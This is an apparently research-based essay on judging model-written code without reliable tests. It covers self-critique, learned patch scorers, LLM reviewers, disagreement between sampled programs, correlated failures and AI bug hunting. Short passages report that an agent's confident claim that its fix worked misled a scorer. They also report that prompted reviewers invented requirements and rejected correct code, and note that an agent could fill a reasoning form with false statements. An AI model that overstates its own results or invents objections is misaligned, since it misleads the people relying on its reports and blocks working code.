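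The scores with hidden tests probably overstate what perfect model-written tests could achieve. The same tests help determine the grade, and many of those in SWE-bench Pro required details missing from the task description, so an agent that sees one fail can learn a detail it had no other way of knowing. The experiment also doesn't compare the revisions with an equal amount of work on new patches.

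The 2024 result therefore no longer holds in its original form. Self-critique made GPT-4's answers worse on most of the puzzles, but with good instructions it greatly improved the plans of later models. It also improved GPT-5.5's programs without outside help, though it made no difference for Claude Opus 4.7. The 2024 finding about outside verdicts has held up better. Where these studies compared a reliable outside verdict with the model's own judgement, the outside verdict did at least about as well, and usually clearly better.

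### Tasks whose rules nobody can write down

For many tasks, no sound verifier is available. Kambhampati's example is improving an essay. People can often tell a good essay from a bad one, but their knowledge is tacit, meaning they can't state it as a complete set of rules. Kambhampati adds that people can easily overrate a model as a critic on such tasks, because there is no verifier to show when its criticism is wrong.

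Programming has tacit requirements too. Some patches passed the tests, but METR's maintainers rejected them only because they were badly written, and no proof checker can determine whether code is too wordy.

Kambhampati proposes letting language models suggest answers and having outside verifiers check whatever they can. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) sets out this design, called LLM-Modulo. If no single verifier covers the whole task, several partial critics each check one aspect, and the system accepts an answer only when every critic does. For a travel plan, one critic might add up the costs and another might check that every connection is possible. For a program, the critics might be a compiler, a test suite and a proof that it doesn't crash. A model trained to rank patches could also serve as a critic, though its judgements wouldn't be guaranteed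 to be correct.

*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024) applied this design to scheduling tasks and raised GPT-4o's score on some of them from 3.43% to 40%. The paper stresses that the results come with guarantees, since the critics must approve every answer the system gives. But the guarantee covers only what the critics check, so the system may send a traveller to a closed museum if none of them checks opening hours. Language models also helped produce the critics in this study, and this can introduce the same kinds of mistakes as a model-written specification.

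Every added critic can also reject correct answers. If five critics each reject 5% of correct answers, independently of one another, together they reject about 23%.

### The cost of setting up a check

Defenders of self-critique reply that outside verifiers take work to build. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) argues that they require considerably more development work and computation. Bohnet and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect a validator for most planning tasks. They add that their critique prompt needs no worked examples, so people can easily use it for a new task. The simplest form of self-critique needs no setup, because the prompt "check your answer" can be used with any question.

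This argument is weaker for the puzzles in their own experiments. The critique prompt that worked best included a formal definition of every action, with its preconditions and effects. VAL reads the same kind of definition, so anyone who has written one for the prompt can also run VAL, which gives better verdicts and needs no model calls. Self-critique with five votes took about 14 model calls per problem.

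The reply is more convincing for tasks that nobody has formalised, such as planning a holiday from a description in ordinary language. But someone still has to do the work of judging a sample of the answers to find out whether the criticism helps.

It also applies to some extent to large software projects, where running tests can take a lot of resources. Lin and colleagues point out that someone has to maintain a working environment for every project and version before an agent can run anything. Without running tests, Claude Code used less than half as many tokens, took about half as long, and solved one to three fewer tasks per hundred.

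## Models that judge code by reading it: learned verifiers, reviewers and agreement between samples

Self-critique is one way to judge a program without tests for the task. Another is to train a separate model to score programs, or to prompt a model to compare the code with the requirement, as a human reviewer would. A third is to draw many programs for the same task and check whether they behave alike. But the people who develop and evaluate these methods still depend on tests, which affects what their results mean.

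### Training a model to score patches

A learned verifier is a model that scores code, with no guarantee that the score is right. Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *R2E-Gym*, trained one to choose among patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks. They took an open model with 14 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Coder, and showed it records of a coding agent's attempts at other tasks. Each record contained the task description, the agent's commentary, the commands it ran, their output, and the final patch. The model learned to answer "yes" for correct attempts and "no" for incorrect ones. Its score for a new attempt is

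*P*(yes) / (*P*(yes) + *P*(no)),

where *P*(yes) and *P*(no) are the probabilities it assigns to the two answers. If these are 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 0.75.

The training labels came from tests. The tasks were past changes to Python projects outside SWE-bench, and if a change had no suitable test, a model wrote one. Any wrong test result becomes a wrong label, and tests from real repositories reject some correct patches and accept some incorrect ones. If these mistakes were random, the scorer might still learn the right pattern, because most labels would be correct. But if a project's tests contain only whole numbers, every patch that fails only on fractions is labelled "yes", and the scorer learns that such patches are fine. An evaluation based on similar tests won't reveal this, because it also counts those patches as correct.

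### Reading and testing together

Jain and colleagues had an agent with 32 billion parameters write 26 patches for each task, then compared several ways of choosing one. For the test-based method, they trained another model to write tests. They kept the patches that did best on the project's existing tests, then chose the one that passed the most new tests.

| How the patch was chosen | Tasks solved |
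|---|---|
| No choice, one patch per task | 34.4% |
| Trained scorer | 42.8% |
| Existing and new tests | 43.7% |
| Trained scorer and existing tests | 47.4% |
| Trained scorer, existing and new tests | 51.0% |
| Perfect choice among the 26 patches | 64.4% |

The combined method keeps only the patches with the highest scores, runs the tests on them, and uses the scores to break ties. When at least one of the 26 patches was good, it chose a good one about four times in five, compared with about two times in three for either the scorer or the tests alone.

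Combining the new tests with the scorer helps because they fail for different reasons. For most tasks, fewer than a fifth of the tests distinguished the top-ranked correct patches from the top-ranked wrong ones. Many tests didn't reproduce the bug, or failed even on the correct patch, so several patches often passed the same number of tests. The scorer rarely produces ties, but an agent's confident description of its own work can mislead it. When the scorer accepted a wrong patch for SymPy, the passages that received the most attention included the agent's statement that the fix worked.

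The measurements by Jain and colleagues suggest that the scorer relies on such commentary less heavily than they conclude. A scorer trained without it solved 41.4% of the tasks, compared with 42.8% for the original. A scorer given only the patch solved 37.6%. So most of the benefit of the record came from the agent's commands and their output, which can include the results of tests the agent ran. Those results are legitimate evidence, but a scorer that uses them isn't judging the code by reading alone.

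Later scorers have kept the same target. Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, describe SWE-RM, a scorer from 2025, as trained to approximate test outcomes. It gives coding agents feedback without running their code, which can save computing time, but its information about correctness is no better than the tests behind its labels. They also mention Agentic Rubrics, a 2026 method in which a model writes criteria for the task and then judges the patch by them. This avoids labels from tests, but the criteria can be wrong or incomplete, like any specification that a model writes.

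### Reviewers that reject correct code

Prompting an existing model to review code requires no training. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) tested how well this works when the reviewer is given only the code and an English description of the task. They used more than 700 short tasks from HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, a collection of classic algorithms with known bugs. Each task came with a correct program and a buggy one, so the researchers could measure both false rejections and false acceptances. The reviewers were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two smaller open models.

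Every model reviewed the programs with three prompts. The shortest asked only whether the code met the requirement, yes or no. A longer one also asked for a brief explanation. The longest asked the model to explain any "no" and then correct the program.

The models frequently rejected correct programs. Jin and Chen found that the models made more mistakes when the prompt asked for explanations and corrections. They think such prompts push a model towards finding fault, so it invents requirements or objects to code that merely departs from common style. The models also accepted some buggy programs, and their explanations didn't always support their verdicts.

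Some of the rejections may have been correct, because some of HumanEval's original reference solutions were defective. But that could explain only a small part of the result, and it wouldn't explain why the wording of the prompt made a difference.

False rejections do more harm if a coding agent acts on them automatically, because the agent may replace a working program with a broken one. Jin and Chen's filter runs both the original program and the reviewer's corrected version on tests, and uses the results to decide whether the objection was justified. This is sensible, but it needs tests, and people mostly use model reviewers because they don't have any.

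### Comparing two patches step by step

Ugare and Chandra got the opposite result when they asked for more detailed reasoning. Their agent compares two patches for the same task and judges whether they would give the same results on the project's tests. It can search the repository and read the tests, but it can't run the code or the tests.

With an ordinary prompt, the agent reasons freely and then answers yes or no. With the structured prompt, it has to fill in a form, starting with what each patch changes and what the tests check. For every test, it then traces what would happen with each patch and states whether the test would pass. If the patches differ, it has to name a test that shows the difference. It gives its conclusion last.

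One example is a bug in Django, which printed two-digit years incorrectly for years before 1000. The year 476 should become "76". One patch calls `format` to write the year as "0476" and keeps the last two characters. The other divides the year by 100 and prints the remainder. With the ordinary prompt, the agent concluded that both patches give "76". With the form, it looked up `format` and found that this Django file defines its own function of that name, which replaces Python's and expects a date, so the first patch crashes.

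These are the shares of correct verdicts:

| | Ordinary prompt | Structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 170 difficult pairs, Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.2% | 88.8% |
| 200 agent patches and their reference solutions, Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.0% | 93.0% |
| The same 200, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.5% | 91.5% |

Half of the 200 patches were correct, so guessing would have been 50% accurate. A simple measure of similarity between the two texts was 73% accurate. On the difficult pairs, the form nearly tripled the number of steps the agent took.

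The experiment used test results as the ground truth. Judging two patches equivalent therefore means only that they give the same results on the existing tests, and they may behave differently on other inputs. The agent also had the tests and, for the 200 patches, the reference solution. Someone had to write these beforehand, so the method saves only the work of setting up an environment to run the code, which can be a lot for large projects. The 93% figure doesn't apply to a reviewer who has just a description and a patch.

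Even with 93% accuracy, the agent can accept many wrong programs if few candidates are correct. If it misjudges 7% of correct patches and 7% of incorrect ones, and only 2% of the candidates are correct, about 21% of those it accepts will be correct. The error rates may also differ between the two groups. On the difficult pairs, the agent wrongly reported a difference in 7% of the equivalent pairs and missed a real difference in 17% of the others. It usually missed a difference because it hadn't followed the code far enough or had overlooked part of a test.

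More reasoning helped here but hurt in Jin and Chen's study, perhaps because the tasks were different, though the order of the steps may matter too. Under Jin and Chen's longest prompt, the model gives its verdict first and explains it only if the verdict is "no". An explanation written after the verdict can't improve it, and a request for a correction may suggest that something is wrong. Ugare and Chandra's form requires evidence before every verdict. No experiment has yet changed only the order to test whether it matters.

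The form doesn't help every model with every task. Ugare and Chandra write that it consistently improves accuracy, but when the agents had to locate 90 bugs in Java programs, Opus 4.5 found four more with the form and Sonnet 4.5 found one fewer. Careful reasoning can also end in a confident mistake, as when one agent thoroughly traced five functions but reported a problem that downstream code already handled.

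Nothing checks the completed form, so the agent can still fill it with false statements. *Agentic Interpretation* (2026) limits the model's role further. An agent gathers evidence about a patch without running it, and fixed rules then determine whether the evidence is enough for a verdict. This is similar to having a model write a proof and a proof checker check it, except that these rules can't guarantee that the evidence is right.

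### What disagreement between samples proves

If two programs for the same task return different results for the same input, at least one of them must be wrong, even if nobody knows the right result. In *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026) use such disagreements to measure error.

For a given model, task and way of generating inputs, the error *E* is the probability that a program drawn from the model gives a wrong result on a random input. The incoherence *I* is the probability that two programs drawn independently give different results on a random input. Unlike the error, the incoherence can be measured using only the model's own programs, without a correct program to compare them with.

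The two are related by

*I* ≤ 2*E*.

The bound holds because two programs can differ on an input only if at least one of them is wrong. Each is wrong with probability *E*, so they disagree with probability at most 2*E*. If they disagree on 10% of random inputs, the error must be at least 5%. If the model never makes a mistake on the task, its programs never disagree, so the method never raises a false alarm.

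This guarantee assumes that each input has exactly one right output. Two correct programs may disagree if a problem has several right answers, as with ordering courses, or if the description doesn't specify the output for some input. In the latter case, the disagreement can at least alert someone to the gap.

There is no guarantee in the other direction, because programs can agree on a wrong result. Take the function that returns the largest element of a list, and suppose that some of a model's programs start the provisional result at 0. For the list −3, −1, −2, these programs all return 0 and the correct ones all return −1. If a share *p* of the programs has the mistake, the error on this input is *p*, and two randomly drawn programs disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*):

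| Share of programs with the mistake | Probability that two programs disagree | Lowest error this implies |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 9% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 18% | 9% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

Agreement between samples can't distinguish a model that is right nine times in ten from one that is wrong nine times in ten if the wrong programs all share one mistake. When every program has the mistake, there is no disagreement to reveal it.

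Agreement also depends on the inputs. If the generator never produces a list of negative numbers, all the programs agree whatever the value of *p*. Valentin and colleagues show how many comparisons are enough to limit the *incoherence*. For example, if 299 comparisons, each with two new programs and a new input, reveal no difference, we can be 95% confident that the incoherence is at most 1%, though the error could still be anything. Drawing about 600 programs for one task would take a lot of computation, so in practice they draw ten and compare them on many inputs.

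One study tested 16 models on HumanEval and MBPP, using inputs made by randomly altering the benchmarks' own test inputs. Disagreement between a model's programs revealed 66% of the HumanEval tasks on which those programs contained errors, and 69% of the MBPP tasks. Using fifty programs instead of ten raised the detection rate by eight percentage points but cost five times as much in model fees. When the programs all agreed, the average error was substantially lower than usual, so agreement is some evidence of correctness.

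The measure works very well for ranking models. Ranking the 16 models by the share of tasks with disagreements gave almost the same order as ranking them by the share of tasks with errors (rank correlations of 0.92 and 0.94). Someone could therefore compare models on new tasks without writing reference solutions. The measure is less useful to a developer who needs one working program. A disagreement shows that the model makes mistakes on the task but not which program to use, and about a third of the tasks with errors have no disagreement.

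### Models that fail together

The obvious way to choose a program, or at least a result, is to go with the majority. Engineers have long done this in N-version programming, in which several teams independently write the same program and a system runs every version and uses the majority result. Voting works best if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson found in an experiment that programs by different people often failed on the same inputs, partly because the programmers had misread unclear specifications in the same way.

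*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of analysis with twelve models, five programming languages and three prompt styles. It used 224 contest-style problems that were neither too easy nor too hard to reveal differences.

If two programs independently fail *F*₁ and *F*₂ of *T* tests, they should share about *F*₁*F*₂/*T* failures. For example, two programs that each fail 10 of 100 tests would share one failure on average. The real programs shared far more. Programs from different models shared fewer failures than programs from the same model, but still many more than expected if failures were independent.

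The researchers then simulated voting. With five programs, the majority passed all the tests for a problem 91% of the time, compared with 88% for a single program. This gain was 0.44 of what voting would have achieved if the programs had failed independently, which implies that independent programs would have reached roughly 95%. With three programs, the fraction was 0.43. When all the programs came from the same model, it fell below 0.3. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the prompt.

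The formula treats all tests as equally hard, but two programs may both fail a test because it is difficult rather than because they share an approach. Nogueira and colleagues reduce this problem by analysing ordinary tests and edge cases separately. They also read some of the faulty programs and found that even programs that failed different tests often had the same underlying fault.

These results help explain why incoherence misses errors, since it normally compares programs from a single model, where failures overlap most. But the overlap somewhat overstates the problem, because two programs can fail the same test with different wrong results, and comparing them still reveals an error. The comparison misses the error only when the wrong results are identical. This happened in Xie and colleagues' Codeforces experiment, where model-written programs with the same wrong answer outvoted three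 correct programs written by people.

Drawing programs from several models should help. The same proof shows that the probability of two models disagreeing is at most the sum of their error rates. But both models could still misread the description in the same way, and adding more models trained on similar data may do little to prevent this.

### Looking for logic bugs without an oracle

A model can also read a program to find particular bugs, without judging the whole program. In December 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of four ways to find logic bugs, which rarely crash a program. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the experiment and its results.

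The researchers collected 21 known bugs from the database SQLite, the image library image-png, and the compression libraries zstd and Brotli. They gave the model, Claude Mythos 5, the code from before each fix. A bug counted as found if the model supplied an input for which the old and fixed code gave different results. The model had three runs for each bug and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. In half of the trials, the researchers also told it which rule the code was supposed to follow.

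| Method | Bugs found from the code alone | Bugs found when given the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by an agent | 11 | 20 |
| Informal proofs of correctness | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with a model's help | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution directed by a model | 0 | 2 |

The two simplest methods, code review and informal proof, did far better than the more elaborate ones. In a code review, the agent reads the code, guesses what could go wrong and tries it out. In an informal proof, it argues in ordinary language that the code is correct, and a step that doesn't work may point to a bug. The difference between the two, eleven against eight, is too small to show which is better.

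Fuzzing is good at provoking crashes, but it needs some other way to detect wrong results that don't cause one. Symbolic execution, which Astrogator uses on Ansible playbooks, did badly for a different reason. When the model had the rule, it found 13 bugs by reading the code in preparation for symbolic execution, but the engine could confirm only two of them.

Giving the model the rule helped greatly, but the researchers knew which rule each bug had broken and supplied only that one. A developer looking for unknown bugs would have to write down all the rules and have the model check each one. The figures for reading with the rule are therefore closer to what a model can do once someone has told it which rule to check.

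The experiment also doesn't measure false alarms. The model wasn't penalized for submitting hundreds of harmless inputs, because the researchers could use the fixed code to pick out the ones that mattered. Someone searching for a new bug has no fixed version, so a person or another tool has to decide which results are wrong. Even so, in a separate round, the researchers used the method to find previously undisclosed bugs in macOS, the Rust compiler, the chip-security project Caliptra, and Linux's eBPF verifier, which checks small programs before the kernel runs them.

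### Confirmed reports and the bugs that remain

Evidence on false alarms comes from a much larger project, in which Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to look for security vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities by May 22 and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers had examined 1,752 of those rated high or critical. Six independent security firms did most of the reviews, and Anthropic did a small number itself.

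The reviewers confirmed 1,587 of the 1,752 reports (90.6%) as real vulnerabilities and agreed that 1,094 (62.4% of all reports) were of high or critical severity. The model had therefore overrated the severity of nearly a third of the real vulnerabilities. Because the reviewers tried to reproduce each problem, their confirmation is much stronger evidence than a second opinion from another model.

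Most reports were still waiting for review. By the same date, outside firms had reviewed 1,900 reports of all severities, of which 1,726 (90.8%) were confirmed, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. Nobody outside Anthropic had examined the other 21,119. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that by October the models had produced more than 29,000 candidates and people had reviewed about 6,000. Anthropic doesn't describe the reviewed reports as a random sample, so the share of real vulnerabilities among the rest could be lower or higher.

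The confirmation rate is the share of reports that are right, and it doesn't depend on how many bugs the model missed. A high rate therefore doesn't show that the scanned programs are now free of bugs. A reviewer who reports one real bug and overlooks a hundred has a confirmation rate of 100%.

Measuring how many bugs a review misses requires programs whose bugs are already known. On the 21 logic bugs, code review without hints found one with Claude Sonnet 4.5, five with Claude Opus 4.5 and 15 with Claude Mythos 5.2. Counting each missed bug as a verdict of "correct" gives a false-acceptance rate on these examples of 95% for Sonnet 4.5 and 29% for Mythos 5.2. Firefox provides a less controlled comparison. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The two versions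 contain different code, and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, but many of the bugs were probably already there during the earlier search.

Even the 29% may be too optimistic for unknown bugs, because a benchmark can include only bugs that somebody has found. Bugs that nobody has found yet are likely to be harder.

Comparing two separate reviews of the same program gives a rough estimate of how many bugs remain. If each review finds 20 bugs and 10 of these are the same, each has found half of what the other found. If the reviews are independent, each has probably found about half of all the bugs, so there are about 40 in total and 10 that neither review has found. But two models that tend to notice and miss the same bugs will have a larger overlap, which makes the estimate too low. If 16 of their 20 bugs were the same, the calculation would give a total of 25, with only one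 left to find, even if both models had missed many more.
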